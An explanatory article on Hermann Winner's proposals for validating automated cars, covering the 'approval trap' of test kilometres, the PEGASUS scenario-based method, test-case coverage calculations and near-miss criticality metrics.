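# Hermann Winner's proposals for scenario-based and virtual validation of automated driving

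## Why counting test kilometres fails, and the ways out Winner proposed

Before a self-driving car goes on sale, its manufacturer and usually a public authority have to decide that it is safe enough for the road. Engineers call gathering evidence for that decision validation. The most obvious way to do it is to drive the car in traffic and count the kilometres and accidents. Hermann Winner, professor of automotive engineering at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt), argued that this distance-based testing is impractical for automated cars, because severe accidents are so rare that the test would have to run for hundreds of millions or even billions of kilometres. A manufacturer could finish developing such a car and then be unable to release it because proving its safety costs too much. Winner called this the approval trap. As a way out, he and his institute proposed testing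 the car in selected traffic situations, many of them in computer simulation.

Winner is a physicist who worked at Bosch from 1987 to 2001, where he led the series development of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, according to his curriculum vitae on TU Darmstadt's *Prof. Dr. rer. nat. Hermann Winner*. From 2002 he headed the university's Institute of Automotive Engineering, which now studies the safety of automated and assisted driving under his successor, Steven Peters (Bayern Innovativ, *Prof. Dr. Steven Peters*). TU Darmstadt's *Farewell of Prof. Winner* (2021) reports that he retired in September 2021 with a lecture on how autonomous driving will escape the approval trap.

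### What the driver used to guarantee

The term "approval trap" comes from a 2011 paper by Winner and Alexander Weitzel, "Die Freigabefalle des autonomen Fahrens" ("The approval trap of autonomous driving"), published in Bruder and Winner's conference volume *Zukunft der Fahrzeugführung*. Google had just disclosed that its cars had recorded more than 200,000 km on busy roads, and some manufacturers were promising production-ready autonomous cars by 2020. Winner and Weitzel thought the optimists had overlooked approval, which they called a possible "showstopper". Walther Wachenfeld, who took his doctorate under Winner, traces the underlying idea in his dissertation to a 2009 text by Winner and Gabriele Wolf on the future of driver assistance. Wachenfeld and Winner gave the argument its best-known form in a 2016 book chapter, "The Release of Autonomous Vehicles".

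Because earlier cars had a person at the wheel, nobody had asked for billions of test kilometres. Winner and Weitzel explain that for adaptive cruise control or a lane-keeping system, the manufacturer has to show that the driver can override the system at any time. If so, engineers assume that assisted driving is at least as safe as unassisted driving, and they do not have to ask whether the machine drives better than a human. Automatic emergency braking is a partial exception, since it acts when the driver has already failed to. But it only has to judge roughly the last second before a collision, a situation that arises about once in a million kilometres.

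Wachenfeld (2017) points out in *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* that the testing of human-driven vehicles relies on the driving licence. When a test driver masters a limited set of example situations, the manufacturer concludes that anyone with a licence will master those situations and all the untested ones too. German law makes the licence depend on age, fitness, training and two examinations, but these conditions also stand in for the tens of thousands of kilometres the applicant has already covered as a road user of some kind, learning how other people behave. The manufacturer can't draw the same conclusion when there is no human driver, and Wachenfeld knew of no valid method for testing the same abilities in a machine.

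The car industry could not borrow a solution from trains or aircraft either. Nuremberg runs a driverless underground line, but trains have a legally closed traffic space and an operations centre that monitors them. Aircraft have air traffic control and mandatory collision warning systems. An automated car shares ordinary roads with cyclists, tractors and, in one of Winner and Weitzel's examples, a herdsman with his cows.

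### The Poisson calculation

That leaves the statistical route, which is difficult because human drivers set a demanding standard. Winner, Graupner and Wachenfeld (2015), in *How to Address the Approval Trap for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate that someone who drives 14,000 km a year for 55 years covers 770,000 km. On German roads a driver is involved in a reported accident about every 340,000 km, but in a fatal one only about every 210 million km.

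The calculation treats accidents as rare events that occur independently of one another, which is the condition for the Poisson distribution. Let λ be the number of fatal accidents to expect during the test, that is, the test distance divided by the car's average distance between fatal accidents. The probability of seeing exactly k of them is then

P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

If no fatal accident occurs during the test, k is zero and the formula reduces to e^(−λ). Suppose the car is only as safe as human drivers, and the test covers three times the reference distance, which is the average distance humans drive between two fatal accidents. Then λ is 3, and the probability that the car completes the test without a fatal accident is e^(−3), or about 0.05. For a less safe car, the probability is even lower. Completing this test without a fatal accident therefore supports the claim that the car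 is safer than human drivers, with a 5% risk of error.

This test is hard for a manufacturer to pass. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of passing. For a 50% chance, λ has to fall from 3 to about 0.69, since e^(−0.69) is about one half. The car must therefore be about 3/0.69 ≈ 4.3 times as safe as human drivers to have even a 50% chance of proving that it is safer.

A more forgiving test would tolerate a few fatal accidents, but it has to be longer to keep the risk of error at 5%. Solving the same two conditions for each number of tolerated accidents gives these values:

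| Fatal accidents tolerated | Test length in reference distances | Safety, relative to human drivers, for a 50% chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.3 times |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.1 times |
| 4 | 9.2 | 2.0 times |

Wachenfeld estimates that a car twice as safe as human drivers would need to be tested over about ten reference distances. One would expect five fatal accidents during such a test, which is easy to overlook when the test is described only in kilometres.

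Shorter tests can easily mislead. Wachenfeld imagines an automated car that is twice as safe as a human driver, and both drive two reference distances. The automated car has a 37% chance of having exactly one fatal accident, and the human has a 14% chance of having none. There is about a 5% chance that both happen, which would make the automated car look more dangerous than the human.

On German motorways, where manufacturers first hoped to sell automated driving, the reference distance is about 662 million km. Ten times that is 6.62 billion km, which a hundred cars driving day and night at 100 km/h would need some 75 years to cover. The manufacturer would have to start again after each change to the system, because the result would hold only for the version tested. In 2011, Winner and Weitzel had arrived at a much smaller figure, about 100 million km at a cost of several hundred million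 euros, because they counted serious accidents, at one per 8 million motorway kilometres, instead of fatal ones. Even so, they thought a manufacturer could perhaps afford the test once, but certainly not after every modification. They also noted that as ordinary cars become safer, the reference distance grows, and the required test distance grows with it.

How firm is the 6.62 billion? The arithmetic is elementary and I know of no serious dispute about it.

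Wachenfeld calls the exercise a theoretical observation with freely made assumptions. The most important assumption is which accidents to count. Reported accidents of every kind happen so often that ten reference distances on German roads as a whole come to 3.4 million km, within the one to ten million that manufacturers already drove for assistance systems. Test driving becomes impractical only when the proof has to cover injuries and deaths. Wachenfeld also leaves aside who caused an accident, although German drivers are responsible for only about 56% of the accidents they are involved in.

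The other debatable input is the requirement that an automated car be no more dangerous than today's traffic. In 2011 Winner and Weitzel presented this as a principle of Western law and applied it separately to every group of road users. Wachenfeld writes that the condition is "in no way imperative" and adopts it only for the calculation. A society could accept a higher risk for a while, in exchange for other benefits or in the hope of safer cars later, which would reduce the required test distance.

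Kalra and Paddock reached much the same result from American accident figures in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND. They calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is again three reference distances, and would take a hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply the evidence on deaths and injuries, though a few million failure-free miles could provide useful evidence about crashes in general.

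### Three ways out

Before his institute became known for a quite different method, Winner wanted to solve the problem by measuring driving skill. In 2011 he and Weitzel proposed a measure comparable to the Elo rating, which ranks chess players by their results. A driving robot that scored higher than experienced, healthy human drivers could then go on the road. They expected the measure to take many hundreds of person-years of research, but they were sceptical of the alternatives too. Engineers shorten durability tests of components by leaving out the harmless loads and increasing the harmful ones, but Winner and Weitzel saw no equivalent for a car whose accidents come from wrong decisions rather than wear. They considered simulation indispensable for development, but nowhere near able to reproduce the variety of several million kilometres of traffic.

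In the 2016 chapter and Wachenfeld's dissertation, the emphasis had shifted to three approaches: introducing automation in small steps, choosing fewer but better test cases, and replacing some real driving with other test tools. Two of these build on ideas that the 2011 paper had doubted.

With stepwise introduction, a manufacturer can reuse a function that already has approval and has to validate only what is new. The steps can concern speed, the type of road or the degree of automation. A developer would start with motorway traffic jams, where cars move slowly and pedestrians are absent, whereas a statistician would start where humans drive badly, because accidents are frequent there and a comparison needs fewer kilometres. Each step also produces data for the next one. Winner and colleagues proposed collecting some of it by silent testing, in which the automation runs in a car that someone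 else drives and engineers judge what it would have done.

Wachenfeld turned this into a strategy for introducing a car before its safety has been proved. He replaced the single demand for a car safer than today's traffic with two more modest demands, that users get an objective estimate of the lowest safety they might be exposed to and that society set a maximum number of accidents it will accept from the technology. The manufacturer then limits how much people use the automation, and relaxes the limit as experience accumulates. This is sensible because customers together quickly drive distances that are impractical for a test fleet. Cars drove about 225 billion km on German motorways in 2013, so they covered 6.62 billion km in roughly eleven days. But the strategy leaves part of the proof until after the sale, and someone has to decide how many accidents are acceptable in the meantime.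 Wachenfeld regards that question as unavoidable but does not answer it.

Wachenfeld describes several methods for choosing fewer test cases by dropping the long stretches in which nothing happens. Engineers can search recorded drives for critical situations, assuming that a car which handles these will also handle easier ones. This requires a criticality metric, which measures how close a situation is to an accident or how hard it is to master. Engineers can also systematically combine the factors that influence safety, without knowing how the system works internally. An optimisation program can vary the inputs of a simulation to search for the cases where the car does worst. Engineers can also try to prove mathematically that a safety concept works, which might make many tests unnecessary. With all these methods, they may omit the test case that matters, and the remaining set no longer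 represents real traffic.

Choosing a test tool involves a similar trade-off. Wachenfeld sorts the tools by whether the vehicle and its surroundings are real, artificial or virtual. On public roads both are real, which makes the result convincing but leaves the situations to chance and exposes other people to risk. On a test track, engineers can stage and repeat situations with real cars. In pure simulation everything is virtual, and tests are cheap, safe and available early in development. But each step away from the road simplifies the test, so the value of a simulated test depends on simulation validity, the degree to which it gives the same result as the real test would. In their 2015 survey, Winner and colleagues listed simulation validity among the things that nobody yet knew how to establish, along with the representative worst cases and the effect of the environment on the car's perception.

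### From a described situation to a test case

Selecting situations requires a way to describe them, and a simulator cannot use a description meant for discussion among experts. The usual solution is the three levels of detail that Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, of the Technical University of Braunschweig, distinguished in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). They drew on discussions with members of PEGASUS, the German research project in which Winner's institute also developed its method, and cited Wachenfeld and Winner's 2016 chapter for the claim that distance-based testing is not economically acceptable.

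A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "On a two-lane motorway, a car overtakes the automated car on the left and cuts in ahead of it." The words come from a fixed vocabulary so that different experts mean the same thing by "cuts in".

A logical scenario expresses this description as parameters with ranges of values. The automated car might travel at 80 to 130 km/h and the other car 5 to 20 km/h faster. The gap between them might be 5 to 50 m when the lane change starts, and the manoeuvre might take 2 to 6 seconds. Engineers can add how likely each value is in real traffic, and conditions that link the parameters, such as that the overtaking car must be faster.

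A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter: 110 km/h, 10 km/h faster, a gap of 15 m, 3 seconds. A simulator or a test track can reproduce the situation only at this level of detail. To turn the scenario into a test case, engineers still have to add the behaviour they expect of the automated car. For example, it should avoid a collision and restore a safe distance without braking so hard that it endangers the traffic behind.

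The three levels make the selection traceable, since anyone can follow a concrete test back to the sentence it came from, but they do not make it small. A single logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, and Menzel and colleagues recommend picking representative values and combining them. They note that the combinatorial method they cite for this generates test cases systematically but offers no way to determine how much coverage is enough.

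## The PEGASUS method and the calculated number of test cases

In the PEGASUS project, which ran from January 2016 to June 2019, German carmakers and researchers tried to turn scenario-based testing into a common procedure. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) coordinated the project, whose 17 partners included Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, the testing company TÜV SÜD, several simulation firms and TU Darmstadt. According to PEGASUS's own presentation of its method, the project cost about 34.5 million euros, of which 16.3 million were subsidies, and took about 149 person-years. According to DLR's *PEGASUS*, each manufacturer had its own approval procedure until then, and the project aimed for a single one that would judge all vehicles by the same criteria.

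The partners worked with one example, a "highway chauffeur" that drives on motorways at up to 130 km/h, follows stop-and-go traffic, changes lanes and brakes in an emergency. This is an SAE Level 3 function, which means the car drives itself but a person has to take over when prompted. Winner's institute contributed functional decomposition, a method for testing the parts of the driving function separately, and worked on metrics for finding critical situations.

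### From a traffic jam to a safety argument

One of the project's examples is a car approaching the end of a traffic jam. The functional scenario is set on a three-lane motorway, in a curve with a 100 km/h limit, in summer rain. The automated car is in the middle lane, and the jam ahead is moving slowly.

Engineers get the details from laws, standards and guidelines, which specify, for instance, how motorways are built, and from test drives, field studies, driving simulators and accident records, which show what happens on them. They convert the recordings to a common format, calculate metrics and assign each recorded event to a logical scenario in a database. The logical scenario for the traffic jam has ten parameters, including a curve radius of 600 to 900 m, a jam speed of 0 to 30 km/h, a speed of 80 to 130 km/h for the automated car and rainfall of 0.1 to 10 mm per hour. The database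 can also store the exposure, or how often the values occur in traffic.

The engineers then create a test case by adding pass criteria and choosing concrete values: a radius of 700 m, a jam moving at 30 km/h, the car approaching at 100 km/h, and 2 mm of rain. In simulation, where the aim is to cover all logical scenarios, a program tests the driving function as software. It varies the values automatically and looks for accidents and other critical cases. The complete car drives only selected scenarios on the test track, including some that regulations prescribe. Engineers replay the track measurements in the simulator to compare the simulation with the track tests.

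In road tests, by contrast, engineers look for surprises to add to the database. They specify the route, weather and time of day but do not try to reproduce particular scenarios.

The project proposed judging each test in four stages. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) lists them as safety distances, absence of collision, causality and mitigation. For the traffic jam, an engineer would ask whether the car kept its distance and avoided a crash. If it crashed, the engineer would ask whether it caused the crash and whether it at least reduced the harm. The results go into a risk assessment, which is part of the argument for releasing the car.

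In *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020) call this last step, from judging single scenarios to judging the safety of the car as a whole, one of the key challenges of the approach. Passing every traffic-jam test does not show how many accidents a car will have per million kilometres.

Two successor projects, SET Level and VVM, moved the work from motorways to cities. SET Level built simulation tools until October 2022 (Galbas, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022, *Application of SET Level results in the VVMethods Project*). VVM's 22 partners worked on a proof of safety for urban intersections.

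### How the combinations multiply

If engineers allow only ten values for each of the ten traffic-jam parameters, they get 10^10 (ten billion) concrete scenarios. Riedmaier and colleagues estimate that a typical scenario lasts about ten seconds, so one computer simulating in real time would need about 3,200 years to cover this single logical scenario.

Christian Amersbach, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Winner's institute, and Winner did this calculation in 2019 with more realistic parameters and got about 10^31 possible test cases. In *Which scenarios need to be tested to ensure automated driving safety*, the Opel engineers Weber, Frerichs and Eberle give about 8×10^23 for a car cutting in, citing Amersbach and Winner. In *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021), Steimle, Weber and Maurer report 1.8×10^37 for an overtaking assistant that another group had studied.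 They advise caution with all such figures because so many assumptions go into them. Even the lowest of these figures, however, is far more tests than anyone can run.

Software testers have long had the same problem, and one of their answers is t-wise coverage. They choose a set of test cases, called a test suite, in which every combination of values of any t parameters occurs at least once, so they don't have to test every combination of all parameters. If a car fails whenever the sun is low, the rain is heavy and the car ahead is close, a suite with t = 3 will include at least one test that contains all three conditions and exposes the failure. If the failure also requires worn lane markings, the suite may miss it.

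The required value of t therefore depends on how many conditions must coincide for the system to fail. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined error reports from several kinds of software and found no failure that required more than six conditions. No such data existed for automated driving. Amersbach and Winner argued that t = 1 is too low because traffic accidents usually have several causes. They assumed that the right value is between 3 in the best case and 10 in the worst.

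They then estimated the size of the suite by taking the t parameters with the most values and multiplying their numbers of values. In an invented example, the sun angle has 20 values, the distance to the car ahead 10, speed 10, lane width 5, rain 4 and road marking 2. This gives 80,000 possible combinations. For t = 3, the estimate is 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 test cases.

The smaller parameters do not appear in the product because their values can be spread over tests that are needed anyway. Leaving out the road marking therefore does not reduce the number of tests, while halving the number of sun angles cuts it in half.

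The rule gives a lower limit because it assumes a suite with no duplicated combinations, and often no such suite exists. For three yes-or-no parameters and t = 2, four tests are enough, which matches the rule. With a fourth parameter the rule still gives four, but the smallest suite has five. The difference is small here and grows slowly with the number of parameters, so it matters much less than the choice of t.

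### Testing the layers separately

Even with t-wise coverage, the test suites for a whole car are large, and functional decomposition is meant to shrink them. Amersbach and Winner divided the driving function into six layers, following an analysis of the human driving task that accident researchers had used. The lowest, layer 0, concerns whether the car can access the information it needs. The next five detect objects, classify them, predict what they will do, plan a manoeuvre and carry it out. Engineers test each layer separately and check what it passes on to the next.

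Each layer needs its own pass criterion, because a criterion for the whole car, such as "no avoidable collision", does not make sense for a camera. Amersbach and Winner proposed deriving the layer criteria from the whole-car criterion by methods such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work back through everything that could have led to it.

In the earlier traffic jam example, the car drives at 100 km/h and the jam moves at 30 km/h. If the car needs one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², it closes about 19 m on the jam before it starts braking and another 63 m while it slows to the jam's speed. The perception layers therefore have to recognise the jam from at least 82 m away. If the planning layer brakes at only 2 m/s², the distance rises to about 114 m. So a criterion for one layer is valid only under particular assumptions about the others, and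 engineers have to revise it when those assumptions change.

Amersbach and Winner expected decomposition to reduce the number of tests in three ways. One is that most parameters affect only some layers. In the invented example, perception depends on sun, distance, rain and marking, which gives 20 × 10 × 4 = 800 test cases at t = 3. Planning depends on distance, speed and lane width, which gives 10 × 10 × 5 = 500. The total is 1,300 test cases instead of 2,000.

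This saving isn't guaranteed. If speed also affected perception, for example by blurring the camera image, perception alone would need 2,000 cases and the total would rise to 2,500. In Amersbach and Winner's own numbers, splitting the tests by layer roughly halved the suite at high values of t but enlarged it at low ones. They added that testing one layer probably takes less effort than testing the whole car, so the total effort might still fall.

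A single layer is also simpler than a whole car, so its failures should depend on fewer coinciding conditions. If t = 2 is enough for each layer in the example, perception needs 200 cases and planning needs 100. In Amersbach and Winner's calculation, lowering t by one made the suite about ten times smaller.

The remaining saving comes from testing perception once for a group of similar scenarios. The sun can dazzle a camera equally whether the car ahead is braking or changing lanes. Amersbach and Winner therefore combined everything that affects perception on a two-lane motorway into one artificial scenario and tested only prediction, planning and execution in the original scenarios. This cut the suite by more than half at low values of t. From t = 9 upwards, it made the suite larger because the combined scenario contains more parameters with many values.

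They applied this to nine logical scenarios. Eight came from PEGASUS, including following, cutting in and approaching a traffic jam. The ninth represented an accident involving a Tesla Model S in Switzerland in May 2016. The last column below converts their results into computing time, assuming each test takes ten seconds on one computer running in real time.

| Required coverage | Test cases for the whole car | Test cases by layer | Computing time by layer |
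| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t = 3 | 6.8 million | 50,000 | about 6 days |
| t = 10 | 6.7×10^14 | 3.1×10^13 | about 10 million years |

Decomposition reduces the test suite by a factor of about 130 at t = 3 and about 20 at t = 10, but the choice of t matters far more. At t = 3, testing the whole car takes only about two years of computing time even without decomposition, and a few dozen computers could finish it in a month. At t = 10, decomposition doesn't help enough to matter. One car driving the 6.62 billion km of the distance-based test without a break would need about 7,500 years, and the method meant to replace that test would take over a thousand times as long. Amersbach and Winner accepted that decomposition has to be combined with other ways of reducing the number of tests.

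### From kilometres to scenarios

In a second 2019 paper, *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, Amersbach and Winner tried to determine the number of tests without having to guess t. They worked out how many scenarios correspond to the required test distance and estimated how many a developer could feasibly simulate. The required number was about one order of magnitude larger.

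If a car met one scenario worth testing every 10 km, a rate invented here for illustration, 6.62 billion km would contain 662 million of them. At ten seconds each, simulating them would take about 210 years on one computer, or about eleven weeks on a thousand.

Amersbach and Winner considered it crucial that everyone involved accept the coverage criterion, and the distance-based calculation is at least a familiar starting point. A gap of one order of magnitude also looks much less discouraging than 10^31 combinations. More computers might close the gap, and Amersbach and Winner hoped to close it by adding other reduction methods.

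The factor of 20 to 130 from decomposition can't be used here to show that the gap has disappeared, because it describes suites built for t-wise coverage, in which a rare combination counts as much as a common one. A number of scenarios derived from test distance has a statistical meaning only if the scenarios occur as they do in traffic. Riedmaier and colleagues likewise write that tests spread over ranges of values support a statement about coverage, while a statement about accident probability also requires the frequency of each scenario. The conversion also depends on the disputed choices behind the 6.62 billion km, such as which accidents to count and how safe the car has to be. Amersbach and Winner noted that representative catalogues of scenarios and adequate simulation models of the sensors were still missing.

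### Weak points in the calculation

The parameter values are the most obvious weakness. Amersbach and Winner chose them by expert judgement and called the choice slightly arbitrary. They thought other values would change the totals but not significantly affect the comparison between the layers and the whole car. The invented example suggests otherwise, since moving a single parameter to another layer turned a saving of 35% into an increase of 25%. In his dissertation, *Functional Decomposition Approach*, Amersbach (2020) was more careful. He concluded that the total effort and the possible reduction, up to two orders of magnitude, depend strongly on the required coverage and on how finely engineers divide the parameters. He left both choices to further research.

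Dividing a continuous range into steps also leaves gaps, whatever the value of t. With 20 sun angles around the horizon, neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart, and a reflection that blinds the camera only within a two-degree window can fall between them. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites a study by Mori and colleagues in which a regular grid of values missed scenarios more critical than any it contained. Neurohr and colleagues point out that perception software based on machine learning can misclassify an object after a minor change in the input, so engineers who ignore these gaps rely on the doubtful assumption that similar inputs always produce similar behaviour.

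The range for t is also weakly supported. The limit of six came from other kinds of software, and Amersbach and Winner extended it to ten as a precaution, without evidence from cars. Riedmaier and colleagues consider this kind of sampling applicable only to coarsely divided parameters and fairly simple systems, such as lane-keeping assistants. The assumption that single layers need a lower t also lacks supporting data, although it accounts for about a factor of ten in the calculated reduction.

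The most serious gap concerns decomposition. Amersbach and Winner wrote that someone still had to prove that separate tests of the layers can fully replace tests of the complete car. A perception layer might recognise the traffic jam in time and meet its own criterion, yet keep switching its label between "car" and "unknown object". A planning layer tested only with steady labels might meet its criterion too, but the two together might brake and release repeatedly until the car no longer has room to stop. Engineers can guard against this with stricter criteria for what passes between layers, but they have to think of the failure first. Researchers could test the claim by planting known faults in a driving function, testing it both by layer and as a whole, and comparing which faults each method finds.

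Neurohr and colleagues at the research institute OFFIS in Oldenburg examined scenario-based testing as a whole and listed 16 conditions that need evidence before such testing can support the approval of a car. Several of these conditions concern the weaknesses just described.

| Step | Conditions that need evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Whole process | Scenario descriptions are expressive and unambiguous. Similar scenarios produce similar results wherever engineers assume so. The process can adapt to changes in traffic. |
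| Finding scenarios | Experts work systematically, with automated support. They can identify all relevant phenomena. Recordings come from representative places and suitable instruments, with valid frequencies. The scenario classes are complete, or there is a good argument for each omission. |
| Setting requirements | Requirements are correct, consistent, complete and valid. Engineers can measure their key elements in the test environment. |
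| Deriving test cases | Dividing ranges into steps does not remove valuable cases. Criticality metrics are valid. Their thresholds are suitable. The search covers the critical cases systematically. |
| Running tests | The simulation, its models and their interactions are valid. |
| Evaluating tests | The results add up to a statement that supports the safety case. Claims about coverage rest on sound statistics. |

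They did not regard the list as exhaustive. Criticism also came from within the project. Bosch, a PEGASUS partner, had set out to examine the weaknesses of the release concept. In the company's final report, *PEGASUS*, Speh, Brade and colleagues sorted the limits they found into three groups, which they called assumption coverage, unfounded evidence and unused evidence.

Researchers now commonly test parts of the system separately, though not in the strong form that Amersbach and Winner needed. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) has separate sections on tests of sensing, perception, planning and control, and in each it looks for test methods, ways of judging the result and measures of sufficient coverage. Such tests help find faults whether or not they can replace a test of the complete car. How to choose concrete test cases also remained an open question after PEGASUS.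 Steimle and colleagues wrote in 2021 that how to derive the "right" ones from generated scenarios was still a research question, and research on it continues in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026).

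## Finding relevant scenarios in recorded traffic

Engineers who search recorded traffic for test cases use a criticality metric to find the rare situations in which something nearly went wrong. Junietz's dissertation under Winner, *Microscopic and Macroscopic Risk Metrics for the Safety Validation of Automated Driving* (2019), also examines whether engineers could estimate the accident rate from the number and severity of near misses. Because near misses are much more frequent than accidents, this method, if it worked, would require far less driving than distance-based testing.

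When the metric is used to pick test cases, it must not miss a critical situation, while a false alarm only means that someone has to look at the video. When it is used to estimate the accident rate, false alarms seriously distort the result because a handful of high values determines it. A given value must also correspond to the same accident probability in every situation, whether the car is approaching a traffic jam or passing close to a lorry.

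*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, distinguishes conditions that make a system err, such as glare, from traffic situations in which an error is likely to cause harm, such as a small gap to the car ahead. Junietz's work deals with the traffic situations. He argues that this is enough for estimating accidents, since a car that sees an obstacle too late will also brake too late. This approach is less satisfactory for picking test cases, because a metric based on the traffic situation does not detect glare that blinds the camera on an empty road.

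### Where time-to-collision goes wrong

The best-known criticality metric is time-to-collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. It gives the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed or direction.

A car 11 m behind a lorry and closing at 20 km/h has a time-to-collision of two seconds, as does a car 67 m from a stationary traffic jam and closing at 120 km/h. The time left before the driver must brake is shorter by v/(2a), where v is the closing speed and a is the strongest possible deceleration. If a is 8 m/s², the driver behind the lorry has about 1.65 seconds left to start braking, while the driver approaching the jam should have braked almost a tenth of a second ago and can no longer stop in time.

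Time-to-collision also does not account for vehicles that are not on a collision course, so it misses a car that overtakes a lorry with 10 cm to spare. It is calculated for one other vehicle at a time, so a car heading for an obstacle gets the same value whether the next lane is free or blocked.

These flaws have led to wrong crash estimates. Junietz describes a study in which Jonasson and Rootzén used time-to-collision to estimate how often a near miss with the vehicle ahead turns into a crash. The recordings contained 14 such crashes and 384 near misses, a crash rate more than a hundred times the estimate. The crashes had happened in slow traffic and the near misses in free-flowing traffic, so the same time-to-collision did not mean the same danger. Åsljung and colleagues predicted no collisions from time-to-collision. They got a result consistent with accident statistics when they divided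 the deceleration a driver needs by the strongest deceleration possible, but this measure works only for vehicles driving one behind the other.

### The least demanding way out

Junietz's own metric, the Trajectory Criticality Index, measures how demanding a situation is for the driver. A program searches for the easiest way out and scores how hard it would be.

The program takes one vehicle at one moment and looks up where the surrounding vehicles went during the next two seconds. Since the recording already contains their movements, nobody has to predict them. The program then tries out trajectories that the vehicle could have followed, changing its acceleration and steering every 0.2 seconds. At each step it calculates three scores between 0 and 1:

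- **Tyre grip:** the acceleration the trajectory requires, in any direction, as a share of what the tyres can transmit to the road.
- **Reaction time:** 0 if the driver has at least two seconds before having to brake or swerve, rising evenly to 1 if no time is left.
- **Steering precision:** how soon a small steering error would bring the vehicle into contact with a neighbour. Junietz assumed an error of 1.4 degrees, which makes a car at 130 km/h drift sideways by about 0.9 m per second.

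Reaction time and steering precision both describe how quickly the driver has to respond, so the program keeps only the higher of these two scores, T. It combines T with the grip score A as A + T − A·T. If a manoeuvre uses 30% of the grip and leaves 1.4 seconds to react, both scores are 0.3 and the total is 0.51. If either score is 1, the total is also 1, meaning the driver cannot avoid an accident on this trajectory.

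The program judges each trajectory by its worst moment, when the total is highest, and looks for the trajectory on which this highest total is lowest. That total is the index, which Junietz usually gives as a percentage. Because such a search can get stuck on a mediocre solution, the program starts it several times, for example from braking, from swerving to either side and from the path the driver actually took.

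A driver who brakes hard for no reason does not raise the index, because an easier maneuver was available. A tailgater doesn't raise it either, as long as the car ahead keeps its speed. Junietz accepted this because the car ahead will sometimes brake in a long enough recording, and the tailgater's index will then go up. The alternative was to model how likely the car ahead is to brake, but he did not think there was enough data for that.

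The index worked as intended in artificial test situations. It was higher for overtaking at a distance of 0.1 m than at 1 m, and higher for approaching a traffic jam when both lanes were blocked than when one was free.

### Near misses seen from a drone

Junietz then applied the index to highD, a set of drone recordings from six straight stretches of German motorway. The recordings follow about 110,000 vehicles for about 420 m each, or over 45,000 km in total. He treated each vehicle's passage as one scenario and kept its highest index value. The index exceeded 10% in 103 scenarios, fewer than one in a thousand, and its highest value was 38%.

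In all four highest-ranked scenarios, a driver came up behind a slower vehicle and changed lanes instead of braking hard. The top one was a late overtake with a speed difference of only 18 km/h. In the second, the driver merged between two vehicles. In the fourth, the driver was travelling 63 km/h faster than the vehicle ahead, then braked and swerved at the same time.

Junietz judged all four critical when he viewed them, but he could not tell whether the drivers had planned their manoeuvres well in advance. If they had, the index would overstate how critical they were. The recordings also lack the direction each vehicle was pointing, so he had to estimate it from successive positions. This makes the index unreliable when vehicles pass each other closely.

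He also thought that an automated car would probably avoid all of these situations by changing lanes earlier or slowing down. This limits what such a search can contribute to a test catalogue. Recordings of human traffic show human mistakes, which help test how an automated car copes with other drivers but reveal little about the mistakes it will make itself.

### From near misses to an accident rate

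The recordings contained no accidents. By the Poisson calculation, driving 45,000 km without an accident shows, at 95% confidence, only that accidents are on average more than 15,000 km apart. To learn more from the same data, Junietz used extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate, from records of lower water levels, how often the sea will rise above a dike. The method uses only values above a threshold, because the many harmless situations would otherwise dominate the calculation and hide how quickly situations become rarer as they become more dangerous.

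The probability that the index I exceeds a critical value I_c is then

P(I > I_c) = γ · (1 + ξ · (I_c − I_thr) / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here I_thr is the threshold, and γ is the share of scenarios that exceed it. The scale σ describes how widely the values above the threshold spread, and the shape ξ describes how slowly the probability of very high values falls. An accident corresponds to I_c = 100.

The predicted accident rate depends heavily on ξ. This example uses I_thr = 12.5, σ = 5, a further invented value of γ = 0.0005, and 420 m per scenario. With ξ = 0.1, the formula gives one accident per 21 million km. With ξ = 0.2, it gives one per 1.6 million km, about 13 times as many accidents. With ξ = −0.1, the index can never exceed 62.5, and the formula predicts no accidents. Junietz had to determine ξ from fewer than 103 values, none above 38, and extrapolate to 100.

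He therefore relied on the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval, 400,000 km between accidents. That is about 27 times the 15,000 km that the accident-free distance alone supports, so the near misses added information. The actual average on German motorways in 2016 was 7.6 million km between accidents, 19 times the pessimistic estimate.

These figures are compatible, but the test was easy to pass. The stretches in highD have no curves, junctions, roadworks or bad weather, and nobody knows their actual accident rate. Junietz thought it might be as low as one accident per 100 million km, so he would have accepted any pessimistic estimate between 15,000 and 100 million km. The 7.6 million km figure is also close to the one Winner and Weitzel had used for serious accidents, and it probably leaves out most minor collisions, which the index would count.

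Junietz concluded only that the test had not falsified the metric. He also varied his design choices. When he started the search from fewer trajectories, the highest index rose from 38% to 78%. The most likely distance between accidents was nevertheless 10 billion km, because the fitted curve fell off faster. The pessimistic estimate changed only by a factor of about two, which supports his decision to rely on it. But when he replaced the straight line for reaction time with a curve based on experiments, even the pessimistic estimate rose above 10 million km. This does not fit his summary, which puts that estimate between 100,000 and 1 million km whatever the parameters.

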